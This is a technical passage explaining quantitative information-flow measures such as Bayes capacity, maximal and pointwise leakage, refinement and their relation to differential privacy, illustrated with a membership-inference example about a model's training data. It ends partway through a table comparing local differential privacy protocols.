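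The choice between average and max-case vulnerability matters when a system occasionally reveals everything. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) notes that a very unlikely output has a negligible effect on the average even if it reveals the secret completely. Suppose a language model prints a particular patient's record in one reply out of a million. That reply adds at most 0.000001 to the average vulnerability, but the max-case vulnerability is 1, so a cautious defender may prefer the max-case measure.

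However, the maximum can also be too strict to be useful. Smith points out that, under a worst-case measure, a password checker leaks as much as a program that prints the password, because the rare answer "accepted" reveals the password completely.

In the membership example with the 10 percent prior, the max-case Bayes vulnerability rises from 0.9 to 0.969. This time the measure does detect a leak, but the increase comes from the low score, which makes the observer surer that the person was *not* in the training set. The measure still does not reflect what the insurer learns from a high score.

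### What a vulnerability measure must satisfy

Since there are infinitely many gain functions, and people can also invent measures without one, it helps to know which measures make sense. In the 2019 paper, Alvim and colleagues consider any rule V that assigns a non-negative number to a distribution, and examine conditions that a reasonable rule might meet. Three of them turn out to be closely linked:

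- **Convexity:** the vulnerability of a mixture of distributions is at most the average of their separate vulnerabilities, with the same weights as in the mixture.
- **No loss from observing:** the posterior vulnerability is never lower than the prior vulnerability.
- **No gain from processing:** the posterior vulnerability obeys the data-processing inequality, so further processing never raises it.

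Convexity is less obvious than the other two. The paper explains it with a game in which someone picks one of two distributions at random and draws a password from it. An observer who knows which distribution was picked can do at least as well as one who knows only the mixture.

If posterior vulnerability is an average over outputs, then convexity, no loss from observing an output, and no gain from processing it are equivalent. The posteriors average to the prior, so convexity makes their average vulnerability at least that of the prior. Processing an output blends some posteriors together, and convexity ensures that blending cannot raise the average vulnerability. Discarding the output is a form of processing that returns the observer to the prior, so if processing never raises vulnerability, observing never lowers it. For any two distributions and any mixture of them, some channel with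 the mixture as its prior has those two distributions as its posteriors. If observing never lowers vulnerability on any channel, the measure must therefore be convex.

A plausible-looking measure can fail these tests. Suppose an attack counts as a success only if the observer becomes at least 85 percent sure of the secret, so that V is 1 above that threshold and 0 below it. In the membership example with the 10 percent prior, the observer is already 90 percent sure of "non-member", so the prior vulnerability is 1. After a high score the observer is only 77 percent sure, and V drops to 0. After a low score V stays at 1. Since 65 percent of scores are low, the posterior vulnerability is 0.65, which would mean that seeing the score made the observer less dangerous. The measure also jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which violates continuity, another of the paper's conditions. Penalizing wrong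 guesses can impose a similar demand for confidence without either problem.

With only two possible secrets, we can plot V against the probability of "member". Bayes vulnerability forms two straight lines that fall from 1 at either end to 0.5 in the middle. With the 10 percent prior, the posteriors are 0.031 and 0.229. Both lie on the same straight line as the prior, so their average vulnerability equals the prior vulnerability. With the 50/50 prior, the posteriors lie on opposite sides of the bend, so the average is higher than the prior vulnerability. The insurer's curve is flat up to 1/6 and then rises, a "hockey-stick" shape that also connects leakage to differential privacy. Its bend lies between 0.031 and 0.229, so this measure does register the leak. The curve for Shannon entropy bends everywhere, so mutual information is positive whenever the output changes the belief.

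Each straight line in such a drawing is the expected reward of one action, and the observer always chooses the action whose line is highest. Any continuous convex curve is the upper edge of a possibly infinite collection of straight lines. Alvim and colleagues use this idea to prove that the g-vulnerabilities are exactly the continuous, convex measures, for any finite number of secrets. Any measure that satisfies averaging, continuity and "no loss from observing" can therefore be expressed with some gain function, even if it was defined without one.

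Max-case measures need only quasi-convexity, a weaker condition than convexity, which requires that the vulnerability of a mixture of distributions never exceed the largest vulnerability among them. When the maximum replaces the average, quasi-convexity, "no loss from observing" and "no gain from processing" are equivalent. Every convex measure is also quasi-convex, so any g-vulnerability works in both the average case and the max case.

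The order of averaging and taking the logarithm also matters. The 2019 paper takes two secrets with prior probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and a channel that reveals the secret a third of the time and otherwise leaves the observer at 50/50. The prior min-entropy is 0.58 bits. Averaging the min-entropies of the posteriors gives 0.67 bits, which would mean the observer knows less after looking. Smith's definition averages the vulnerabilities first, which gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This equals the prior vulnerability, so the leak is zero.

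## Bounds that hold for every adversary

The leakage formulas so far need a prior and a gain function, and the people who run a system seldom know either. Alvim and colleagues noted in 2014 that people do not choose passwords uniformly, so a uniform prior is often wrong. The value of a fact can also change after its release. Someone's favorite dish may be harmless to reveal today, but it could become sensitive as medical researchers find more links between diet and disease. A safe limit on leakage should therefore depend on the channel alone.

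### Bayes capacity

To calculate the Bayes capacity of a channel, take the largest entry in each column and add these entries up:

capacity(C) = the sum, over all observations y, of m(y), where m(y) is the largest C[x, y] in column y

In the membership example, the largest entry is 0.8 under "high" and 0.7 under "low," so the capacity is 1.5. No observer can use this service to multiply an expected gain by more than 1.5, whatever the prior and the gain function, as long as no gain is negative. Researchers call this result the Miracle Theorem. The proof takes three steps:

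1. Fix an observation y and an action w. The action contributes the sum over x of π[x] · C[x, y] · g(w, x) to the posterior vulnerability. Replacing every C[x, y] with m(y) cannot make this sum smaller, because neither π[x] nor g(w, x) is negative.
2. Now m(y) is a common factor. It multiplies the sum of π[x] · g(w, x), which is the expected reward of w without any observation and so is at most V_g(π). Even the best action after y therefore contributes at most m(y) · V_g(π).
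3. Adding up over all observations gives V_g(π, C) ≤ capacity(C) · V_g(π).

With the 50/50 prior and an observer who guesses once, the ratio is exactly 1.5, so the limit cannot be lower. With the 10 percent prior, the same observer gained nothing from the score, but an observer with a different gain function still reaches 1.5. Alvim and colleagues construct this function by rewarding a correct guess in inverse proportion to its prior probability. Here a correct "member" earns 1 and a correct "non-member" earns 1/9, so either guess has an expected gain of 0.1 before the score. Afterwards, guessing "member" on a high score contributes 0.08 and guessing "non-member" on a low one contributes 0.63/9 = 0.07. The total is 0.15, or 1.5 times the starting value. The same construction reaches the limit for any prior that gives every secret some probability. For the cancer test in the previous section,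 where a simple guess showed zero leakage, it gives 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83.

The proof fails at its first step if gains can be negative, because replacing C[x, y] with a larger number then makes a loss larger. Suppose the insurer earns 5.1 for flagging a member, loses 0.9 for flagging a non-member, and gets 0.1 for leaving someone alone. With the 10 percent prior, its expected gain rises from 0.1 to 0.23, a factor of 2.3, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. An analyst can avoid this problem by adding a constant to every gain so that none is negative, which does not change the difference between the posterior and prior vulnerabilities. With the insurer's original gains of 5, −1 and 0, adding 1 makes the prior vulnerability 1. The posterior vulnerability is then at most 1.5, so the insurer's expected profit per person is at most 0.5. The actual profit is 0.13.

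The theorem also assumes that observers judge an uncertain reward by its ordinary average. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* allows other ways of averaging and shows that the leakage can then exceed the Bayes capacity. For example, a risk-averse observer might average the square roots of the possible rewards and square the result. The leakage to that observer can be at most the square of the capacity.

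*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines separate capacities for an unknown prior, an unknown gain function, and both. The sum of column maxima gives the capacity when both are unknown, and Alvim and colleagues showed that it also does so when only the gain function is unknown. An analyst who knows the observer's goal but not the prior might get a tighter limit, but they found no efficient method to compute it for an arbitrary goal. Additive leakage, which is measured as a difference, is harder still to bound. Even for an observer who makes a single exact guess, deciding whether the largest additive leakage over all priors exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

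### Maximal leakage and other names

In information theory, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reached the same number by a different route in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They consider an observer who wants to guess something that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness. In their main example, an eavesdropper on a remote login sees when each keystroke travels over the network. The timings are the channel's input, but the eavesdropper wants the password, which the timings only hint at. Because nobody running the system knows exactly how passwords and timings are related, Issa, Wagner and Kamath take the largest factor by which the observation could raise the chance of a correct guess, over everything the observer might want to guess. They call the logarithm of that factor maximal leakage and prove that it equals the logarithm of the sum of column maxima.

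Their construction reaches the limit by splitting likely secrets into smaller pieces. With the 10 percent prior, suppose the non-members fall into nine equally large groups, the members form a tenth, and the observer wants to know which group a person is in. All ten are equally likely, so a blind guess succeeds 10 percent of the time. After seeing the score, the observer succeeds 15 percent of the time.

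The result also stays the same if the observer makes several guesses, or picks a target only after seeing the output. An observer who needs only an approximate answer cannot exceed it. The logarithm is also called "min-capacity" or "Sibson mutual information of order infinity," after a family of measures that includes Shannon's mutual information as order 1. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) surveys the family and its uses, including hypothesis testing and biometric security.

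Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. In the membership example with a 50/50 prior, mutual information is 0.19 bits and maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. An observer may therefore have a good chance of guessing correctly even when mutual information is low.

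The formula limits the capacity to at most the number of possible outputs, since no entry exceeds 1, and at most the number of possible secrets, since each row adds up to 1. Membership has two possible values, so its capacity lies between 1 and 2. Issa and colleagues show that the capacity also limits the absolute rise in the chance of a correct guess to at most 1 − 1/capacity, which is one third for a capacity of 1.5.

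The choice of measure can change which defense looks best. An obvious way to hide someone's typing rhythm is to hold each keystroke for a random time before sending it. Issa and colleagues compare this with storing keystrokes and releasing them in batches at fixed intervals. In their model, when both defenses delay keystrokes by an average equal to the typical gap between keystrokes, random delays multiply the capacity by e² (about 7.4) during each such gap, and batches multiply it by e^1.5 (about 4.5). The batches have a size limit, and the chance of exceeding it in any one interval is around one in a trillion.

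### What processing can and cannot do

The data-processing inequality states that V_g(π, C · R) ≤ V_g(π, C) for every prior π, every gain function g, and every channel R that takes C's output as its input. Negative gains are no problem here. To prove it, consider one final output z. The observer who sees only z has to choose a single action w, and its contribution is:

the sum, over y, of R[y, z] · (the sum, over x, of π[x] · C[x, y] · g(w, x))

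An observer who sees y can choose a different action for each y, so their total is at least as large as that of an observer who sees only z. Each row of R sums to 1, so summing this observer's total over all z gives V_g(π, C). Anyone who sees the output of C can apply R themselves, so they get no advantage from having R already applied.

The capacity of a cascade is also at most the capacity of its second stage. A service that can only answer "yes" or "no" therefore has a capacity of at most 2 per reply, however much its model has memorized. In the earlier example, the weights channel W has capacity 0.875 + 0.75 = 1.625, the score channel R has capacity 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the cascade has capacity 1.5, which is below both.

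The limit also covers secrets that the system never handles. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, imagined an observer who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even though he is not in it. Alvim and colleagues treat such a correlation as an extra channel from the fact the observer cares about to the data the system uses. The leak about that fact is then at most the capacity of the system's own channel, even if people discover the correlation years later.

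### Several observations

An observer who gets several outputs can learn more than one output reveals. Issa and colleagues prove that if two observations are independent once the secret is fixed, their combined capacity is at most the product of the two capacities. Suppose the observer gets a score from each of two models, both of which behave like the example, and the scores are independent for a given membership status. The limit is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The actual channel is:

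| | high, high | high, low | low, high | low, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| member | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| non-member | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| column maximum | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The column maxima add up to 1.55. The limit of 2.25 is useless, since the capacity for a secret with two values cannot exceed 2. It is so high because it multiplies column maxima that come from different rows. For "high, low", it multiplies 0.8 from the member row by 0.7 from the non-member row to get 0.56, although the probability of that pair is at most 0.21 for either a member or a non-member.

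The product is exact when the two scores concern two different people whose membership is independent. The secret then has four possible values, and an observer can be 2.25 times as likely to guess both memberships correctly after seeing the scores as before. Multiplying capacities is therefore reasonable when each output concerns new data, but it gives a loose bound when many outputs concern the same fact.

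Scores from the same model all depend on the same weights, so they are not independent given membership status. The data-processing inequality gives a better limit for such scores. If an observer queries the weights from the earlier cascade and R adds fresh noise each time, the capacity is 1.50 after one score, 1.50 after two, and 1.59 after three. The second score does not raise the capacity because a "high" and a "low" cancel out, and two equal scores lead to the same guess as one. With further queries, the capacity approaches but never exceeds 1.625, the capacity of the weights themselves.

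If the observer's second query depends on the first answer, the more general bound is the capacity of the first channel multiplied by the largest capacity the second channel can have after any first answer.

### Refinement

Capacity gives each channel one number, but the channel with the lower number can still leak more to a particular observer. Refinement is a stricter comparison. Channel B refines channel A if either of these conditions holds:

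- Someone can produce B by processing A's output, so that B = A · R for some channel R.
- B never leaks more than A, for any prior and any gain function.

The two conditions are equivalent, a result known as the Coriaceous Theorem. The first implies the second by the data-processing inequality. The converse holds because the channels that one can make by processing A form a convex set. If B lies outside this set, a flat surface separates B from it. The coefficients of that surface, shifted to be non-negative, are the gains of an observer who learns more from B than from A.

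In the membership example, the score refines the weights, because C = W · R. Many pairs of channels have no such relation in either direction. Consider a service that never returns a score but raises a flag for some members:

| | flag | no flag |
|---|---|---|
| member | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| non-member | 0 | 1 |

The flag's capacity is 1.4, slightly below the score's 1.5. With a 50/50 prior, an observer with one guess is right 70 percent of the time after seeing the flag and 75 percent after seeing the score. The score is useless to the cautious accuser from the previous section, who gains 1 for a correct accusation and loses 19 for a false one. But with the 10 percent prior, the flag gives this accuser an average gain of 0.04 per person, because a flagged person is certainly a member.

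The posteriors show why neither channel refines the other. Processing a channel's output can only average its posteriors, so every new posterior lies between the old ones. With the 10 percent prior, the probability of membership becomes 0.031 or 0.229 after seeing the score, and 0.0625 or 1 after seeing the flag. Averaging the score's posteriors cannot give 1, and averaging the flag's cannot give 0.031. Refinement requires one channel to be at least as informative for every purpose, but a channel that confirms membership well may rule it out poorly.

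Gonze and colleagues compared seven methods for scrambling data on users' devices, including the one behind Google's RAPPOR system for the Chrome browser. Researchers usually rank such methods by how accurate the company's statistics are at a given ε. Gonze and colleagues found that some methods reputed to be optimal are incomparable with their rivals, and that others refine some of them. When one method refines another, a user is at least as safe with it against every observer, but when two methods are incomparable, the choice depends on which attack the designer fears most.

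Américo and colleagues proved that refining a component, meaning replacing it with a more secure one, can make the whole system leak more. Suppose a system prints a secret bit correctly half the time and flipped the other half, without showing which. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing. Now suppose a part that prints a random bit replaces the part that flips the secret. On its own, the new part reveals nothing, while the old one revealed the secret to anyone who knew that it flips the bit. But the whole system now prints the true bit three times out of four, so its output leaks information about the secret.

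### Rare outputs that reveal everything

The main objection to Bayes capacity is that, like the other averages in the previous section, it can hide a rare output that reveals everything. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, give two channels for a secret with three equally likely values. One of them is:

| | output 1 | output 2 | output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
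| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second channel prints the true value with probability 2/3 and each wrong value with probability 1/6. Both channels have capacity 2. But output 3 of the first channel, which appears in one run out of six, proves that the secret is c, while the second channel never makes the observer more than 67 percent sure of the secret.

Issa and colleagues state that their measure assumes a designer who can tolerate outputs that reveal the secret, if such outputs are rare enough. This may be reasonable for an engineer protecting one machine, but less so for a hospital whose model could expose many patients.

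Pointwise maximal leakage answers the objection by measuring one output at a time. For an observation y, it starts from the largest factor by which the observation multiplies the probability of any secret:

factor(y) = the largest value, over x, of P(x | y) / π[x] = m(y) / p(y)

The published measure is the logarithm of this factor. No observer with non-negative gains can increase its expected gain by more than this factor, because the expected gain of any action w after y is the sum over x of P(x | y) · g(w, x), which is at most factor(y) times the sum over x of π[x] · g(w, x). An observer can reach this limit by betting on the secret whose probability rose by the largest factor.

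In the membership example with the 10 percent prior, a high score multiplies the probability of membership by 0.8 / 0.35 = 2.29, which is its factor. A low score multiplies the probability of non-membership by 0.7 / 0.65 = 1.08, so its factor is 1.08. The average factor, weighted by how often each score appears, is 0.35 × 2.29 + 0.65 × 1.08 = 1.5, the Bayes capacity. The average factor equals the Bayes capacity for every channel and every prior that gives each secret some probability, because multiplying m(y) / p(y) by p(y) leaves m(y), and the sum of m(y) over all outputs is the Bayes capacity.

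The two measures can differ greatly when observations are repeated. Two high scores from the separately trained models raise the probability of membership to 44 percent, 4.4 times the prior, even though the capacity of the pair of scores is only 1.55. Most pairs reveal much less.

In their 2022 paper, Saeidian and colleagues also responded to doubts about measuring single outputs at all. Earlier researchers had tried it with the ratio of Bayes vulnerabilities and given up, partly because that ratio can fall below 1. In the example, this happens after a high score, which makes the observer less sure of the best guess. The pointwise factor never falls below 1, because it covers every goal instead of one. The earlier researchers also warned that a system leaks information when it withholds its most revealing outputs. If the service refused to return high scores, a refusal would reveal that the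 score was high. Saeidian and colleagues accept this point, but argue that a designer still needs to know how much each output reveals.

Pointwise leakage can be small even when an output makes a secret much less likely. A low score reduces the chance that the person is a member from 10 to 3.1 percent, yet its leakage factor is only 1.08. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a companion measure for observers who want to avoid mistakes. Someone who always answers "non-member" is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 3.1 percent of the time after a low score, so the risk of error falls by a factor of 3.25. This measure is infinite if an output rules out a secret entirely.

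The larger drawback of the pointwise measure is that it again depends on the prior. The factor for a high score is 2.29 if 10 percent of people are members but 1.45 if half are. In *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*, Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026) compromise by taking the worst factor over all priors that give every secret at least a minimum probability. For the membership channel, the worst factor is 1.56 if the minimum is one half, 2.8 if it is 10 percent, and 3.5 in the limit as the minimum approaches zero. This limit is the max-case capacity, and its logarithm is the ε of differential privacy for this channel.

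### Pointwise guarantees after further processing

Requiring a small factor for every output can be too strict, so a designer might promise that the factor stays below some level except with a small probability δ. This promise can fail when someone processes the output. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, show this with four equally likely secrets and the following channel:

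| | output 1 | output 2 | output 3 | output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Outputs 1 and 2 each reveal the secret and have a factor of 4, but together they appear in only 10 percent of runs. Outputs 3 and 4 have a factor of 10/9, or about 1.11. The designer can therefore promise a factor of at most 10/9 in 90 percent of runs. Suppose someone then reports only whether the output was in the pair {1, 3} or the pair {2, 4}. Each report appears half the time and has a factor of 1.2, so the promise fails in every run.

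The data-processing inequality still holds. Merging the outputs lowers the average factor from 1.4 to 1.2 and the largest from 4 to 1.2. But it also spreads the leak from the rare, revealing outputs over the common ones, so the factor exceeds 1.11 more often. The promise was only about how often that happens. Probabilistic versions of differential privacy have the same defect.

An observer can also mix a tiny share of outputs 3 and 4 into outputs 1 and 2. The revealing outputs then appear slightly more than 10 percent of the time and have a factor just under 4, so ignoring the worst 10 percent of runs no longer excludes them. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi prove that such processing can always raise the guaranteed level to at least the smallest factor in the set the designer meant to ignore.

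Their remedy builds the processing into the definition. The "envelope" at δ is the smallest leakage bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ however anyone later processes the output. In the example, the envelope at 10 percent is a factor of 4, the most that any channel could leak about four equally likely secrets. The bound of 1.11 therefore gave no protection against an observer who processes the output.

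The envelope is hard to calculate exactly, but Bayes capacity gives an upper limit of capacity/δ. This limit holds because a positive quantity with an average of 1.4 can be 14 or more at most 10 percent of the time, and processing never raises the average. For the four secrets, the limit at δ = 10 percent is 14, which is useless because no factor can exceed 4. The limit becomes useful when each secret is very unlikely in advance. If a secret has a million equally likely values and the channel has capacity 1.5, the limit at δ = 1 percent is 150, while the factor could otherwise reach a million. Someone who runs several channels on the same data can multiply their capacities and then divide by δ.

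If every output has the same factor, the envelope equals that factor for every δ, so allowing a small probability of failure does not lower it. For randomized response, in which people sometimes give a random answer to a sensitive question, Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi derive upper and lower limits and find no consistent relation to the (ε, δ) guarantees of differential privacy. *On the Information Leakage Envelope of the Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) studies the envelope for Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD adds to gradients.

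## How leakage relates to differential privacy

Bayes capacity and the ε of differential privacy are both computed from the same table. Bayes capacity is the sum of the largest entry in each column. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the ratios between entries in a column, so that no observation is more than e^ε times as likely for one dataset as for a neighboring one.

In the membership example, the two rows stand for two neighboring datasets, one with the person's record and one without it. The ratio between the rows is 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 for a high score and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for a low one. The smallest ε that covers both ratios is ln 3.5, or about 1.25, while the Bayes capacity is 1.5. A real training run would have to meet the differential privacy condition for every pair of neighboring datasets, and the example covers only one.

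### Epsilon as a worst case

The figure of 3.5 is also the channel's max-case capacity, the largest factor by which a single observation can multiply an observer's expected gain, for any prior and any non-negative gain function. The previous section showed that after observation y this factor is at most m(y)/p(y), the largest entry in the column divided by the probability of y. Since p(y) is an average of the column's entries, it is at least the smallest of them, so the factor is at most the column's largest entry divided by its smallest.

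A sufficiently lopsided prior can bring the factor arbitrarily close to that limit. Suppose an observer is 99 percent sure that the person is a member. A low score then has probability 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.205, and it raises the chance of non-membership from 1 percent to 3.4 percent, a factor of 3.41.

The max-case capacity is never below the Bayes capacity, but Gonze and colleagues point out that the two measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. The flag from the previous section, which 40 percent of members and no non-members receive, has a Bayes capacity of 1.4, slightly less than the score's 1.5. Its max-case capacity is infinite, because 0.4 divided by 0 has no finite value. The flag is therefore safer than the score by Bayes capacity but offers no protection by max-case capacity.

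### How much average leakage a given epsilon allows

In 2011 Alvim and colleagues calculated the largest average leak that a given ε permits. Suppose one person's entry can take v values, all equally likely, and an observer gets one guess. The argument has three steps:

1. One can rearrange any ε-private channel, without changing ε or the guesser's success rate, so that each secret has its own column and the largest entry of the whole table, M, stands where the secret's row and column meet.
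2. Each column then has M as its maximum, and no other entry in the column can be smaller than M/e^ε.
3. Each row therefore contains M once and v − 1 other entries of at least M/e^ε. The row adds up to 1, so M is at most e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε).

M is the guesser's chance of success. Without the channel the chance was 1/v, so the leakage is at most

v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)

and its base-2 logarithm is the limit on min-entropy leakage. With v = 2 and e^ε = 3.5, the limit is 1.56. The score reaches 1.5, because only one of its two columns has the full ratio of 3.5. A channel that reports the truth seven times out of nine has that ratio in both columns and reaches 1.56 exactly.

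For a whole database, the limit is this factor raised to the power of the number of people. With 100 people and one yes/no fact about each, a blind guess at all 100 facts has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being right. A mechanism with e^ε = 3.5 can raise that chance to at most 1 in 82 billion. The same ε therefore allows a very large multiplicative leak about the database but only a modest one about each person.

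A small ε guarantees a small average leak, but the converse is false. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that leakage can approach zero while ε goes to infinity. For example, suppose a mechanism flags one member in a million and no non-members. Its Bayes capacity is only 1.000001, but anyone who sees the flag knows for certain that the person is a member. A large ε may therefore mean only that a very revealing output occurs very rarely.

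### Trade-off functions

A trade-off function preserves more information than a single ε, which keeps only one ratio from the table. The observer runs a test that classifies records as "member" or "non-member". The false-positive rate α is the share of non-members classified as members, and the false-negative rate is the share of members classified as non-members. The trade-off function f(α) gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each α.

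In the example, three tests determine the whole curve. Always answering "non-member" gives the point (0, 1), answering "member" only after a high score gives (0.3, 0.2), and always answering "member" gives (1, 0). Choosing randomly between two of these tests can give any point on the line between them, so the curve consists of two straight segments. A 1933 result by Neyman and Pearson guarantees that no test does better, because the best test answers "member" for the outputs with the highest ratio of member to non-member probability.

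| False-positive rate | Score in the example | Lowest rate that e^ε = 3.5 allows | Output that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.733 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first piece falls by 2.67 for each unit of α, the channel's ratio for a high score, and the second falls by 1/3.5, its ratio for a low score. The ε guarantee uses the larger ratio of 3.5 in both directions, so it overstates how strongly a high score indicates membership.

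Dong, Roth and Su used these curves to define f-differential privacy, or f-DP. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if its trade-off function lies on or above a given curve f for every pair of neighboring datasets, taken in either order. Swapping the roles of members and non-members moves the example's middle point to (0.2, 0.3), so the best guarantee for this system is the curve through (0, 1), (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2) and (1, 0). An (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which f has three straight pieces, the last one flat.

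### Refinement and the trade-off order

Refinement asks whether one system leaks no more than another to any observer. In *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (December 2025), Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi proved that for two secrets this test agrees with comparing the systems' trade-off functions, though refinement looks far stricter. One system's trade-off function lies on or above another's everywhere exactly when someone could produce the first system's output by processing the second's.

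Their proof needs only one family of observers, those with "hockey-stick" gain functions. Such an observer either accuses someone of being a member or stays silent. A correct accusation earns 1, a false one costs h, and silence earns nothing. The insurer in the earlier section had these gains with h = 0.2, in units of 5, and the cautious accuser had h = 19. With a 50/50 prior, an observer who accuses at false-positive rate α has an expected gain of

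½ · (1 − f(α) − h · α)

In the example, accusing after a high score gains ½ · (0.8 − 0.3h), which is positive when h is below 2.67. If no such observer gains more from system B than from system A for any value of h, then B refines A.

δ can be interpreted using the same observers. For a given ε, the smallest possible δ is the largest value, over all sets S of outputs and both orders of the datasets, of Pr[S] under one dataset minus e^ε · Pr[S] under the other. This is twice the expected gain of an accuser with h = e^ε. For e^ε = 2 (ε ≈ 0.69), the score gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, and 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.3 with the datasets swapped. The larger value is δ, so the score is (0.69, 0.3)-private as well as (1.25, 0)-private.

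The theorem also gives a most revealing channel for each (ε, δ). With probability δ it reveals the secret outright. Otherwise it gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the wrong answer the rest of the time. A two-row channel satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when some processing of this channel's output reproduces it. In the example, the most revealing channel gives the person's true membership status with probability 7/9. The processing step reports "high" whenever the channel answers "member" and one time in ten when it answers "non-member." A member then gets a high score with probability 7/9 + 2/90 = 0.8 and a non-member with probability 2/9 + 7/90 = 0.3.

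The curve thus determines the leakage about whether one record was used, for every prior and gain function. This no longer holds when the secret has more than two values, such as which of 50 diseases a person has. Separate curves for each pair of values do not determine how well an observer can choose among all 50.

Two curves can also cross. The flag's curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 0). It lies below the score's curve until the false-positive rate reaches about 0.19 and above it afterwards, so the flag is better for an observer who must avoid false accusations, and the score for one who can tolerate them. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, argue that crossing is normal in private machine learning. They give two settings of DP-SGD that both satisfy (4.00, 0.08)-differential privacy, but their guarantees differ at every other ε. A trainer can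 move between such settings without noticing by enlarging the batches to fill a graphics card's memory and adding noise until the reported (ε, δ) pair is the same.

For systems whose curves cross, Kaissis and colleagues compare the smallest error rate an observer can reach at each prior, and take the largest difference between the systems as the designer's worst regret. Choosing the score over the flag raises the observer's success rate by at most 14 percentage points, at a prior of 62.5 percent. Choosing the flag over the score raises it by at most 11 points, at a prior of 27 percent. A designer who minimizes regret would therefore pick the flag, although it reveals two in five members with certainty. The measure weighs all errors equally, so it has the same limitation as Bayes vulnerability.

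### Sampling and repetition

DP-SGD uses a random batch at each step, so a given record is usually left out. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi model this by placing another channel in front of the mechanism. A non-member's record is never in the batch, and a member's is in it with probability γ. In the combined channel, the member row is therefore a mixture of the mechanism's two rows, with weight γ on the row for a record in the batch.

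With γ = 0.1 and the example's numbers, a member gets a high score with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, against 0.3 for a non-member. Sampling lowers the largest ratio from 3.5 to 1.17 and the Bayes capacity from 1.5 to 1.05. Applying the sampling step P to the most revealing channel C gives a largest ratio of 1.25, which bounds the ratio for every mechanism with the same ε. This works because matrix multiplication can be regrouped. If a mechanism M = C · W, then P · M = (P · C) · W, so the sampled M still refines the sampled C. The method yields a full trade-off function for the sampled mechanism, much like an earlier analysis by Dong, Roth and Su.

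The protection depends on keeping the draw secret. If the trainer told members and non-members alike whether their number had been drawn, the Bayes capacity would still be 1.05, because nine times in ten the output would reveal nothing. But the largest ratio would return to 3.5 for anyone whose number was drawn.

ε has a clear practical advantage when mechanisms are run repeatedly. If two mechanisms have parameters ε₁ and ε₂, running both satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε₁ + ε₂, even if the second query depends on the first answer. But the sum can be far too pessimistic. Two independent scores, each with e^ε = 3.5, have a combined ratio of 12.25, which would allow a test with 9 percent false positives to miss only 7 percent of members. With the actual channel, such a test must miss 36 percent.

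Privacy losses add up more slowly under Gaussian differential privacy than under ε-differential privacy. A mechanism has parameter μ if telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the squares of these parameters add. A hundred queries with μ = 0.1 each come to 1, while a hundred with ε = 0.1 each come to 10. But μ is also a single number, and it misses the benefit of sampling. If a value between 0 and 1 is included in a sum only with probability p, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is then added, the smallest valid μ is 1/σ for every p above 0.

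Exact accounting keeps the full privacy curve at each step, and numerical software can combine the curves. Regehr and colleagues show that this method can fail when an analyst chooses how much privacy to spend on the next query after seeing the last answer. A filter that stops the analyst when the combined curve reaches the budget can allow more privacy loss than the budget permits. The filter is safe for every budget only if the curves of all permitted combinations never cross, which rules out nearly all realistic sets of queries. With an (ε, δ) budget, the overrun grows only with powers of logarithms. Summing ε or μ² remains valid even when the analyst chooses spending based on earlier answers.

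### Seven protocols with the same epsilon

Local differential privacy does not require a trusted collector. Each user's device randomizes its own value before sending it, so each row of the channel corresponds to a possible value, and any two rows must satisfy the ε condition. Gonze and colleagues derived the Bayes capacity of seven such protocols. With 50 possible values, a blind guess would be right 2 percent of the time.

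| Protocol | What the device sends | Bayes capacity | Success of one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary local hashing | A random hash function and one of 2 scrambled buckets | 1.9 | 4% |
| Thresholding with histogram encoding | 50 yes/no bits, each after noise and a cutoff of 0.75 | 4.0 | 8% |
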